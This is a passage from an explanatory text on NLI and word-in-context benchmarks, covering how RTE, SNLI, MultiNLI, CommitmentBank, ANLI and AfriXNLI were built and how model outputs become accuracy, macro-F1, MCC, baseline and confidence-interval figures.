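Manning's side looks stronger when the premise is that Jorma Ollila joined Nokia in 1985 and took the helm in 1992. Someone searching for people who have been Nokia's chief executive wants the system to find Ollila. That inference requires knowing the idiom "take the helm" and something about how companies are run, and it is hard to separate the two. The example of the peasant and the civilian raises the same difficulty. That peasants are usually civilians could be part of the word's meaning or a fact about peasants, and anyone applying a rule that excluded world knowledge from the test would have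 to decide which.

Labelling each item with the kind of knowledge it needs would answer much of the objection without removing any items. GLUE's diagnostic items have such labels, and Poliak argues that researchers should rely more on datasets that isolate particular phenomena. The main RTE sets have no such labels, so their scores combine every kind of inference. The problem has probably shifted for today's large language models. They have learned that Paris is in France, but they have also learned about Reeve's accident, and a model that uses that fact will get the SuperGLUE item wrong.

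### Two labels or three

The first two challenges used only two labels, entailment and no entailment. Many other datasets use three:

- **Entailment:** given the premise, the hypothesis is most probably true.
- **Contradiction:** given the premise, the hypothesis is most probably false.
- **Neutral**, or "unknown": the premise leaves the question open.

Poliak quotes two items from the early challenges that show the problem with using one label for both contradicted and unsupported hypotheses. In one, the premise is "Capital punishment is a catalyst for more crime" and the hypothesis is "Capital punishment is a deterrent to crime". In the other, the premise is that Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany, and the hypothesis is that he is a Wimbledon champion. Both are labeled "not entailed", but the first hypothesis conflicts with its premise, while the second is true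 and just not stated in its premise. A system that took the second premise to deny Becker's Wimbledon titles would still label the item correctly.

Losing this distinction matters more for some uses than others. Someone checking a summary against its source needs to know whether a doubtful sentence conflicts with the source or merely goes beyond it. Someone searching documents for support for a claim can ignore both kinds of sentence, so NIST's *RTE5 Pilot Guidelines* treat that search as a choice between yes and no. *The third PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and Dagan, 2006) reports that the organisers tried out the finer distinction in a pilot task, and the fourth challenge brought contradiction into the main task.

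Merging three labels into two requires no new judgments, but recovering the original three requires people to judge the pairs again. SuperGLUE merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label in both RTE and GLUE's diagnostic items, so that a model trained on RTE can answer the diagnostic items. A SuperGLUE score on these items therefore does not show whether a model can distinguish contradiction from neutral.

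Logically, two sentences contradict each other if they cannot both be true. "A woman is talking on the phone" and "A woman is sleeping" can both be true of two different women. They conflict only if the reader assumes they describe the same woman at the same moment, and datasets with three labels rely on readers making that assumption.

### How the main datasets came about

The annotators for the first RTE challenge built pairs differently for each of the seven applications. For question answering, they took a question and a passage that an existing program had offered as containing the answer, then turned the question and its answer into a statement. For example, "Who is Ariel Sharon?" became the hypothesis about Israel's prime minister. For information extraction, which collects facts of a given type from text, they looked for news sentences that seemed to report, for example, a killing,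 and wrote the killing as a hypothesis. For reading comprehension, they wrote statements about news stories, as a teacher might for a high-school class.

The annotators replaced pronouns with names where they could, so that each pair made sense alone. They ignored tense, because the premise and hypothesis might come from documents of different dates. For example, "The minister will visit Prague" could entail "The minister visited Prague". A second annotator then judged each pair without seeing its source, and the organisers dropped the roughly 20% of pairs on which the two disagreed. One organiser removed about 13% more as possibly controversial, leaving 567 development and 800 test items. An "entailment" label thus means that two people agreed that a typical reader would draw the conclusion. The filtering removed many of the borderline cases at issue in the dispute over definitions.

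Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues, in *The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge*, took most of their examples from the output of real systems to make them more realistic. Premises grew longer, from an average of 25 words in the first challenge to 39 in the fourth. By the fifth, according to *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (2018), much of the premise was often irrelevant to the hypothesis, and picking out the relevant part was itself a difficult task. SuperGLUE's RTE combines the first, second, third and fifth rounds, so a single accuracy figure covers all these kinds of item.

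**SNLI and MultiNLI.** The RTE sets had only hundreds of items per round, too few to train the neural networks that became standard in the 2010s. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI, 2015) and its successor MultiNLI have several hundred thousand each. Their makers got these numbers by paying crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write the hypotheses. For SNLI, as Poliak describes, a worker saw the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. From the caption "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog", SNLI has these three:

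- A woman is on the phone. (entailment)
- A woman is walking her dog. (neutral)
- A woman is sleeping. (contradiction)

In the training data, a label mostly records which relation the worker was trying to write a hypothesis for. For development and test items, several other workers judged the pair, and the majority decided the label. Because the writers knew the intended label, their hypotheses contain clues to it that a system can exploit.

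MultiNLI applies the same method to premises from many kinds of written and spoken English. One item shows how loosely crowdworkers could interpret "follows". Its premise is that tax records show Waters earned around $65,000 in 2000, and its hypothesis is that the records "show clearly that he earned a lovely $65k". The item is labeled "entailment", although the hypothesis adds "lovely" and drops "around". Under the PASCAL guidelines, annotators had to answer False if any part of the hypothesis went beyond the premise, so a strict annotator could reject this item. A model trained on MultiNLI learns to accept such additions.

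**CommitmentBank** uses a clause from each premise as the hypothesis. The premises come from the *Wall Street Journal*, British fiction and recorded telephone conversations. People rated how committed the writer or speaker was to the truth of the clause, and SuperGLUE uses the passages on which the raters agreed more than 80% of the time. The label is "entailment" if the writer or speaker treats the clause as true, "contradiction" if they treat it as false, and "neutral" if they take no position.

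The labels in CommitmentBank often depend on a single verb. Someone who says "Ann doesn't know that the shop has closed" assumes that it has closed. "Ann doesn't think that the shop has closed" leaves this open, or even suggests that the shop is still trading. The label doesn't depend on whether the shop has actually closed or on what Ann believes. CommitmentBank therefore tests a narrower skill than RTE and requires little knowledge of the world. This brings it closer to the kind of inference that Zaenen and colleagues wanted to test.

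**ANLI.** For Adversarial NLI (2020), Yixin Nie and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write examples that a model would mislabel. Each worker received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit them, and immediately saw the model's label. If the model was wrong and other people confirmed the worker's label, the item could go into the test set. The team did this in three rounds, with a stronger model each time. The three labels mean the same as in SNLI, but the items were selected because particular models of 2019 got them wrong. They need not be as hard for people or later models, and they do not represent how often such inferences come up in ordinary text.

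**AfriXNLI.** Translators made this benchmark for African languages from XNLI, an earlier multilingual test with the same three labels as MultiNLI. Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, used it in 16 languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba. Translators can keep the gold label only if the two sentences have the same relation after translation. "She left early" entails "A woman left early" in English, but Swahili and Yoruba pronouns do not distinguish "he" from "she", so a direct translation of the pair would be neutral and the "entailment" label would be wrong.

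Tiwari and colleagues suspect that ambiguous translations affect scores. They gave two models random samples of 50 to 500 items, and in Yoruba accuracy fell as the samples grew. They conclude that small samples make models look better than they are because they contain too few difficult and ambiguous items. But a random sample of 50 contains, on average, the same share of hard items as a sample of 500, so chance in the small samples explains the drop at least as well. Only native speakers checking the translated pairs could show how many of the English labels are still correct.

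## How does a model's answer become an accuracy or a macro-F1 score?

The gold label of a test item is a single word such as "True" or "neutral", but a language model produces a list of numbers or a stretch of text. A program has to convert that output into one of the allowed labels, and a formula then combines all the labels into one score. Researchers can do each step in several ways, so two careful evaluations of the same model on the same dataset can report different scores.

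### Getting a label out of a model

The simplest method, for word-in-context items, is a similarity cut-off like the one Mujko and Schlechtweg used: the program answers "same meaning" if the shared word's two embeddings are similar enough. The usual measure of similarity between two such lists of numbers, or vectors, is the cosine:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For u = (1, 2) and v = (2, 1), it is 0.8. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados set the cut-off on WiC's development set, trying values in steps of 0.02. The cut-off is the only number the method takes from labelled data, so the score mostly reflects the embeddings. The method suits entailment badly because swapping the two sentences can change the entailment label but not the cosine.

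A trained classifier can learn a one-way relation such as entailment. To fine-tune BERT, Wang and colleagues joined the two texts into one input, with a marker at the start and another between the texts. A small classifier on top of BERT used the start marker's vector to compute a probability for each label, and the most probable label was the answer. For WiC, the classifier also received the vector of the shared word. The classifier has one output per label, so it can only answer with one of those labels.

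The two methods gave different results for essentially the same model. In 2019, the large version of BERT got 65.5% of WiC's test items right with Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados's cut-off. It got 57.4% when they trained a small network on BERT's ready-made vectors, perhaps because the training set was too small for the network. Wang and colleagues reached 69.5% by fine-tuning BERT itself.

For prompted models, a program can compare probabilities directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the program looks up the probabilities of "True" and "False" and takes the larger. Suppose "True" gets 0.30, "False" gets 0.20, and other words, such as "The" and "Both", share the rest. The label is then True, although the model would usually start its reply with some other word. For a label of several words, the program multiplies probabilities,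 so the probability of "not entailment" is the probability of "not" times the probability of "entailment" after it. Long labels therefore tend to get low probabilities, and many tests have the model choose between letters instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes scoring the letter as far simpler than scoring a whole answer.

This method dates from a time when models followed instructions poorly. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), researchers ranked the options by probability for models such as GPT-3 because the text these models wrote was hard to interpret. The method still has advantages. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which uses it for mathematics questions, points out that the program never has to find the answer inside a conversational reply and that the same model gets the same score every time.

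Scoring a model by its most probable label can misjudge it, because that label may differ from the answer the model would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, in models trained to follow instructions, the probabilities of the first word were a very poor guide to the written answers and depended more on the format of the prompt than those answers did. In *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a test built from healthcare exams, choosing by probability left no question unanswered, but scores were notably lower than with prompting for a written answer. The program used in that test scored each option separately, so the model could not compare them. The method also works poorly for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because their replies do not begin with a label.

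When a model writes out its answer, the program has to find the label in the text. Zhou and colleagues made this easier by requiring every reply to end with the word "Answer" and the label in double square brackets. Models don't always follow the required format, so many programs try several patterns in turn. The program in *ABCD* (2026) looks first for "answer is", then for "Answer:", then for the text of one of the options. If it finds none of these, it takes the last sentence of the reply. If a pattern occurs more than once, the program uses the last occurrence, since a model may mention several options before giving its final answer.

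A program that searches a reply for "entailment" will also find it in "not entailment" and may record the opposite of what the model wrote. A reply may also contain both labels. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025), which had models choose between two hypotheses, treated any reply that named both as invalid. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used a second language model to extract the chosen option from each reply, with pattern matching as a fallback. This method found a usable answer in 101,977 of 102,048 cases, but the second model can make mistakes of its own.

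### How the wording of the question changes the score

Once a program can extract the label reliably, the score still depends on the question. Hayashi (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Capability to Identify Lexical Semantic Equivalence*, asked four models whether the shared word in each WiC item had "identical", "the same", "similar" or "related" meanings, and told them to reply only T or F. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are history, but the effect of the wording is still instructive. These are the accuracies on WiC's 1,400 test items, in percent:

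| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 61.6 | 75.5 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| the same | 66.1 | 76.9 | 61.1 | 66.1 |
| similar | 65.1 | 77.6 | 58.6 | 65.3 |
| related | 59.2 | 75.9 | 52.7 | 55.9 |

GPT-4o's score varies by about 2 points across wordings, while the scores of the two small open models, Llama and Mistral, vary by more than 10. Llama did best with "identical", GPT-3.5 and Mistral with "the same", and GPT-4o with "similar". In a study that used only one wording, the choice of wording could therefore change the gap between two models, and sometimes their order. Llama beats GPT-3.5 by 1.7 points with "identical" but trails it by 5 with "the same".

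Overall accuracy also hides much of the effect of wording. When Hayashi changed "the same" to "similar", GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose by 0.7 points, or about 10 items, but its accuracy on same-meaning pairs rose from 72.6% to 78.9%, while its accuracy on different-meaning pairs fell from 81.3% to 76.4%. Llama went from mostly answering "different" to mostly answering "same", so its accuracy rose from 42.0% to 85.6% on same-meaning pairs and fell from 80.1% to 31.7% on different-meaning pairs. These changes nearly cancelled out, and its overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 points.

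The looser word makes a model more willing to answer "same", and "similar" can suit WiC because its creators had removed the closest senses. The prompt Hayashi prints may have weakened the effect, because the adjective changes only in the opening question. The instruction about when to answer T still uses "identical", so a model that received "related" also received a stricter criterion.

Hayashi also reversed the question, asking for example whether the meanings were "distinct", and then swapped the answers. GPT-4o scored 76.7% with this wording, close to its usual level. Mistral labelled all 1,400 pairs as different, which gives exactly 50%.

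Asking for an explanation can matter as much as the choice of adjective. Zhou and colleagues tested each model with two prompts, one asking for only the label and one asking it to state the word's meaning in each sentence first. With the second prompt, the smaller Mistral model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 73.0% on a new set of pairs with clearly separate meanings. On pairs with finer distinctions, the average accuracy of the six models fell slightly, from 67.7% to 66.8%. Zhou and colleagues explain the drop by arguing that describing each use draws attention to small differences that the gold labels ignore.

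A researcher who tries several prompts has to choose one without looking at the test set, because otherwise the reported score is partly luck. On WiC's training items, the prompt wording that worked best for GPT-4o was "related", which scored 78.6%, but on the test items "related" came third.

### The confusion matrix

After the labels are extracted, they can be counted. Take a model that has labelled 100 entailment items, of which 50 have the gold label "entailment", 40 "contradiction" and 10 "neutral". A confusion matrix shows how often each gold label received each answer:

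| Gold label | Answered entailment | Answered contradiction | Answered neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | **46** | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Contradiction | 4 | **36** | 0 | 40 |
| Neutral | 5 | 4 | **1** | 10 |
| Total | 55 | 42 | 3 | 100 |

The right answers are on the diagonal, in bold. Accuracy is their share of all items:

accuracy = (46 + 36 + 1) / 100 = 83%

This looks good, yet the model recognised only one of the ten neutral items. To make such a failure visible, researchers compute scores for each class, meaning each label:

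- **Precision** = right answers for the class / all the model's answers of that class. It shows how far one can trust the model when it gives this label.
- **Recall** = right answers for the class / all items with that gold label. It shows how many of the class's items the model finds.
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. A model therefore cannot get a high F1 by giving one label to everything, which would make recall perfect and precision poor. F1 can also be computed straight from the counts, as twice the right answers divided by the sum of the model's answers and the gold items for that class. The worked case gives:

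| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 46/55 = 0.836 | 46/50 = 0.920 | 92/105 = 0.876 |
| Contradiction | 36/42 = 0.857 | 36/40 = 0.900 | 72/82 = 0.878 |
| Neutral | 1/3 = 0.333 | 1/10 = 0.100 | 2/13 = 0.154 |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores:

macro-F1 = (0.876 + 0.878 + 0.154) / 3 = 0.636

The neutral class makes up a tenth of the items, but its F1 carries a third of the weight in macro-F1. If the model had correctly labelled one more neutral item that it called a contradiction, accuracy would have risen by 1 point, to 84%, and macro-F1 by nearly 5, to 0.684. If it had instead correctly labelled one more entailment item that it called a contradiction, accuracy would have risen by the same amount, but macro-F1 by less than 1 point. This sensitivity is useful if the rare class matters, but it also means that a few items or wrong gold labels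 can change macro-F1 a lot.

Some papers report weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes, weighting each by its number of gold items. Here it is 0.805, much closer to accuracy than to macro-F1, because the neutral class again has only a tenth of the weight. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

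Micro-F1 pools the counts of all classes before computing precision and recall. When every item has one gold label and gets exactly one answer, micro-F1 always equals accuracy, so reporting both adds no information. They are equal because every mistake lowers both pooled precision and pooled recall. If the model calls a neutral item "entailment", for example, it has given a wrong "entailment" answer and also missed a neutral item. With 17 mistakes in the worked case, pooled precision and pooled recall are both 83/100, and so is their harmonic mean.

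### Two formulas called macro-F1

The name "macro-F1" covers two formulas. The one above computes an F1 score for each class and then averages them. The other averages precision over the classes, averages recall over the classes, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the worked case, average precision is 0.676 and average recall is 0.640, so the second formula gives

2 × 0.676 × 0.640 / (0.676 + 0.640) = 0.657

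That is 2 points higher for the same 100 answers. Opitz and Burst (2019) proved in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the second formula never gives a lower value than the first, and that the two agree only if precision equals recall in every class. With two classes, the gap can approach 0.5.

One of their examples comes close to that limit. Of 10,200 items, 100 have gold label A and 10,100 have gold label B. The model answers B on only 100 items, all correctly, and A on the rest, so it is right on 200 items, or 2%. Class A has perfect recall and a precision of 0.01, while class B has perfect precision and a recall of 0.01. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so the average F1 is also 0.02. But average precision and average recall are both 0.505, so the second formula gives 0.505.

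The choice of formula can also change which of two systems ranks higher. In an example from Opitz and Burst, a stronger bias towards one class raises the F1 of averaged precision and recall from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the average of per-class F1 scores from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend averaging the F1 scores, and ask researchers at least to state which formula they use. Wang and colleagues specify the average of F1 scores for CommitmentBank.

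Opitz examined 42 papers on the results of SemEval classification competitions and found a formula for the evaluation measure in only 23.8% of them. Macro-F1 was the most common measure. At least one competing team tuned its system for one version of macro-F1 and learned later that the organisers had used the other.

### Answers that fit no label

All these formulas assume that every item gets one of the allowed labels. A classifier or a comparison of probabilities guarantees this, but a written reply may not match any label. The model may refuse, discuss both options without choosing, or give the right answer in words the program does not recognise. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the model T5, counts a reply that matches no label as wrong, such as "hamburger" in an entailment task. The models never gave such a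 reply, because fine-tuning had taught them to write the labels.

Pattern matching sometimes fails to find an answer in a prompted model's reply, and the failure rate varies greatly. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists these rates for multiple-choice questions. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the rate was 0.1% on the ARC-Challenge science questions and 25.2% on GPQA, a set of much harder ones. For the smallest EuroLLM model, it was between 66% and 99% on the six tests, so a low score for that model is weak evidence of what it knows.

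Evaluators differ in how they score replies that contain no readable answer. Suppose a model receives 100 word-in-context items, gives a readable answer to 80 and gets 64 of those right. Its accuracy is 64% if the other 20 count as wrong and 80% if they are excluded.

| Treatment of the 20 unreadable replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 64% |
| Replace each with a random label | about 74% |
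| Leave them out | 80% |

*More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in small models, counts unreadable replies as wrong, which penalises a model for bad formatting as well as bad reasoning. ABCD fills in a random option, which gives credit for answers the model never gave. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* leaves unreadable replies out. This is harmless there, since there were only 71, but it can inflate the score of a model that fails to answer mainly on hard items.

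*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped 17% of replies on average because its program could not find the answer or the model's stated confidence in it. If a model gets 80% of the remaining 83% right, its accuracy on all items could be from 66% to 83%, depending on how many of the dropped replies were right. Readers can work out this range only if a paper reports how many replies it dropped.

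Unreadable replies also make micro-F1 differ from accuracy. In the example of 100 items, 64 of the model's 80 readable answers were right, so pooled precision is 0.80. Pooled recall is 64/100, because the 20 items without a readable answer still count as missed. Micro-F1 is then 0.71, which matches none of the figures in the table.

A scoring program can easily make macro-F1 far too low by treating unreadable replies as a separate class. Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.8 on "True" and 0.8 on "False", and one of its 1,400 replies is unreadable. The program records that reply as "invalid" and then averages over every label it finds in the data. No item has "invalid" as its gold label, so the F1 for that class is 0 by the usual convention. The average becomes (0.8 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 = 0.53. One unreadable reply has cut the score by a third, and a hundred would have added the same zero. To avoid this,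 the program should average only over the labels that the task allows, and count an unreadable reply as a missed item of its gold class.

### Which measure goes with which task

SuperGLUE scores WiC and RTE by accuracy, which suits them because both have two labels in roughly equal numbers, so a model cannot score well by ignoring one label. On a test set split evenly between True and False, accuracy is also the average of the two recalls. For example, GPT-4o's recalls of 0.726 and 0.813 with "the same" average to its accuracy of 76.9%. But a middling accuracy can still hide a strong lean towards one answer, as in Llama's results, and language models often lean towards "different" on WiC. Opitz suggests reporting the recall of each class when there are only a few classes, which for WiC means one extra number.

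CommitmentBank's score is the average of accuracy and macro-F1, so the worked case would get (83.0 + 63.6) / 2 = 73.3. Macro-F1 is also useful on other tests with unbalanced classes. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) tested models on grammatical features that often have one very common value and several rare ones. GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.367 but its macro-F1 was only 0.228, so it did worse on the rare values than its accuracy suggests.

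Macro-F1 can vary between training runs on small datasets. T5's developers trained the same model ten times from different random starting points. Its F1 on CommitmentBank's development set averaged 91.2, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, while the deviation on most tasks was below 1% of the score. They attribute this partly to the small size of the set, which they count as 56 items. A lead of 2 or 3 points on this task may therefore come from the random start alone.

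Macro-F1 depends on how many items of each class a test contains, even though it is usually justified as counting all classes equally. Suppose the test in the worked case had 50 neutral items instead of 10, and the model labelled them in the same proportions as before, still getting one in ten right. More neutral items would be wrongly labelled "entailment" or "contradiction", which would lower the precision of those classes. Macro-F1 would drop from 0.636 to 0.549, and accuracy from 83% to 62%. Only the average of the three recalls would stay the same, at 0.640. Opitz calls this average macro recall and shows that it is the only common measure that does not depend on the number of items in each class. A macro-F1 from one entailment dataset is therefore hard to compare with a macro-F1 from another, even for the same model.

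SuperGLUE uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to score GLUE's diagnostic entailment items, whose labels need not be evenly split. MCC measures how strongly the model's answers are related to the gold labels, with "entailment" counted as yes and anything else as no. It is 1 if the two always agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they always disagree. The calculation uses four counts: hits (entailments the model labels correctly), misses (entailments it labels incorrectly), false alarms (other items it labels as entailment) and correct rejections (other items it labels correctly).

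MCC = (hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) / √(yes answers × no answers × yes items × no items)

Merging "contradiction" and "neutral", as SuperGLUE does, leaves the worked case with 46 hits, 41 correct rejections, 9 false alarms and 4 misses. Accuracy rises from 83% to 87%, because calling a neutral item a contradiction no longer counts as a mistake. The coefficient is

MCC = (46 × 41 − 9 × 4) / √(55 × 45 × 50 × 50) = 0.74

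An MCC is therefore usually well below the matching accuracy, and it is not a percentage of right answers. On SuperGLUE's diagnostic items, for instance, Wang and colleagues estimated that people reach an accuracy of 88% and an MCC of 0.77. Opitz proves that an additional wrong answer can sometimes raise the MCC.

GLUE had scored the same items with all three labels, using a version of the coefficient for more than two classes:

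MCC = (accuracy − chance) / √((1 − B) × (1 − G))

Here, chance is the agreement expected if the answers were unrelated to the gold labels. It equals each label's share of the answers times its share of the gold labels, summed over all labels. B is the sum of the squared shares of the answers, and G is the same sum for the gold labels. In the worked example, chance is 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.42 × 0.40 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.446, and the coefficient is 0.70. The two-label version gave 0.74 for the same 100 answers, so diagnostic scores from GLUE and SuperGLUE are not directly comparable.

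## What score would guessing get?

A system that ignores the text still scores well above zero, because some of its answers match the gold labels by luck. Its score depends on the number of labels, how often each one occurs and the measure used. Researchers usually compare a model with one of two guessing methods. The majority-class baseline is the score from giving every item the test's most frequent label. Random guessing picks labels by chance, either with equal probability or in proportion to their frequency in the test.

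### The score of a constant answer

Suppose a test has K labels and the most frequent one covers a share p of the items. A system that always gives this label is right on exactly those items, so its accuracy is p. Its macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all labels, takes three steps:

1. For the most frequent label, recall is 1, because the system finds every item of that class, and precision is p. The F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p).
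2. For every other label the system has no right answers, so the F1 is 0.
3. The average over all labels is 2p / (1 + p), divided by K.

SuperGLUE reports results for a system that always guesses the most frequent label, so the formula can be checked against them. On CommitmentBank, that label covers 48.4% of the test items, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.484 / 1.484 = 0.652. Averaged over the three labels, this is 0.217, matching the reported 21.7%. For RTE and WiC, SuperGLUE reports only accuracy, but the formula can be used to calculate F1.

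| Test | Labels | Accuracy of a constant answer | Macro-F1 of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank | 3 | 48.4 | 21.7 |
| RTE | 2 | 50.3 | 33.5 |
| WiC | 2 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

Over all eight SuperGLUE tasks, the most-frequent-answer system averages 47.1. A system that averages the vectors of the words in the input, ignoring their order, scores lower, at 44.3. Fine-tuned BERT averages 69.0, about 22 points above the most-frequent-answer system, which hardly uses the text.

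### Coins and dice

A guesser that picks uniformly at random among K labels gets 1/K of the items right on average, even if some labels are more common in the test than others. If it instead picks each label as often as that label appears in the test, its average accuracy is the sum of the squared label shares. The worked case in the previous section had 50 entailment items, 40 contradictions and 10 neutral items, so this second guesser would average 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 42%.

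This guesser's expected macro-F1 is 1/K, where K is the number of classes. *MoVa* (2025), a paper on detecting moral values in text, derives the F1 for one class. Suppose the class makes up a share r of N items. The guesser gives this label to rN items, and a share r of those are right by chance, which makes r²N right answers. Precision is r²N / rN = r, and recall is the same, so the F1 is r. The shares of all K classes add up to 1, so their average is 1/K. Opitz proves that no guesser can expect a higher macro-F1, and that a guesser reaches 1/K only by matching the class frequencies.

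| System, on the worked case | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | 50.0 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| Each label equally often | 33.3 | 30.6 | 33.3 |
| Each label as often as in the test | 42.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| The model | 83.0 | 63.6 | 64.0 |

Of the three guessing strategies, giving the same answer every time gets the highest accuracy but the lowest macro-F1. Only average recall gives all three the same score, which is one reason Opitz favours it.

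On WiC, random guessing and always giving the same answer both get 50% accuracy, but random guessing gets a macro-F1 of 50 and a constant answer gets 33. Macro-F1 would therefore have distinguished Hayashi's Mistral model, which answered "different" for every pair, from random guessing.

Some papers report the F1 of the "yes" class alone, and on that measure always answering yes beats flipping a coin. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a classifier with no information gets its highest expected F1 by answering yes to everything. Its expected F1 is 2bc / (a + c), where a is the number of yes items, b is their share of all items, and c is the number of yes answers. WiC has 700 True items among 1,400, so a coin that gives 700 yes answers gets 0.50 and a system that always answers True gets 0.67. An F1 of 0.67 on WiC's True class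 is therefore no evidence of understanding.

The two baselines can also be far apart. On the grammar questions of Arčon and colleagues, picking an option at random would score 23.4%, and always giving the most frequent value of each feature would score 53.9%. GPT-4o scored 36.7%. Arčon and colleagues conclude that the models have picked up broad patterns but lack finer distinctions. This is reasonable, but the majority baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the answer frequencies, which the prompted models were not given. A model can know something about many individual languages and still score below this baseline.

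### A perfect score without reading

A system that always gives the same answer gets a mediocre score at best on accuracy and macro-F1, but it does well on some other measures. One is the gender parity score for Winogender, a SuperGLUE diagnostic set that checks whether a system treats men and women alike when it works out whom a pronoun refers to. The set consists of pairs of entailment problems whose premises differ only in the pronoun's gender. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the system gives the same answer both times, so a system that never changes its answer scores 100%.

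A system that always gives the same answer gets a parity score of 100.0, higher than the 99.3 that Wang and colleagues estimate for people, but its accuracy is only 50.0, against 99.7 for people. Fine-tuned BERT had a parity of 97.8 and an accuracy of 51.7, so its answers rarely changed with the pronoun's gender but were correct only slightly more often than guesses would be. Wang and colleagues warn that a high parity score means nothing without high accuracy. The same is true of any measure of consistency, such as how often a model repeats its answer when a researcher rewords the question.

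### How a system can do worse than guessing

WNLI is the GLUE task that turns puzzles about pronouns into entailment items. Wang and colleagues had only 634 training pairs for it, and some training premises reappear in the development set with the other hypothesis and the opposite label. Suppose the training set pairs "Anna thanked Ruth because she had helped" with "Anna had helped", labelled "not entailment", and the development set pairs the same premise with "Ruth had helped", which is an entailment. A system that has memorised the premise and its label will wrongly answer "not entailment". If every development item repeated a training premise in this way, a system that relied on perfect memorisation would score 0%, while random guessing would score about 50%.

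WNLI's test set used new examples from fiction books, and 65% of them were "not entailment". No system in the GLUE paper beat the 65.1% earned by always giving that answer, and the paper listed 65.1% for all of them. As late as May 2019, *Human vs. Muppet* reported that no system on the GLUE leaderboard had beaten it either. Several papers had called the task broken, but people's score on WNLI was among their highest on the nine tasks. Within months, developers who generated extra training examples by rule reached 90.4%. Too little training data therefore explains the earlier failures better than a faulty task does. In SuperGLUE's version of the puzzles, the training, development and test sets share no sentences.

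### How much of a score is luck?

A test's items are a sample of all the items its makers could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this uncertainty with every result. For a system with accuracy s on n items, the standard error is

SE = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval runs from s − 1.96 × SE to s + 1.96 × SE. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true accuracy.

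| Test set | Items | Accuracy | 95% interval, points either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC, test | 1,400 | 50% | 2.6 |
| WiC, test | 1,400 | 77% | 2.2 |
| RTE, test | 3,000 | 90% | 1.1 |
| CommitmentBank, test | 250 | 90% | 3.7 |
| CommitmentBank, development | 57 | 90% | 7.8 |

The RTE row uses GLUE's figure of 3,000 items, because the 300 in SuperGLUE's list is probably a misprint.

Halving the interval takes four times as many items, because its width shrinks with the square root of n. On a small test, guessing can therefore produce a wide range of scores. For example, Vázquez Abuín and Garcia's newly written test sets have 172 Galician pairs and 174 Spanish pairs. Random guessing on a set of that size would score between about 42.5% and 57.5% in 95 of 100 tries, and all eight of their models scored in that range.

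The formula assumes that the items are independent, but they often aren't in tests that ask several questions about one text. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller computed a standard error of 1.34 after accounting for this dependence and 0.44 when ignoring it. The problem is small for WiC, which has at most three test pairs per word. It matters more for entailment sets like SNLI, in which three hypotheses share a premise, and for scores that pool translations of the same items.

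With few items, the formula itself becomes unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests for systems whose true accuracy they had set themselves. With 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. A system that gets all 57 CommitmentBank development items right shows the flaw most plainly, since its standard error is 0 and the interval has no width at all. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

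(s + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for 57 right answers out of 57 runs from 93.7% to 100%. For 51 out of 57, it runs from 78.9% to 95.1%, while the normal approximation gives 81.5% to 97.4%.

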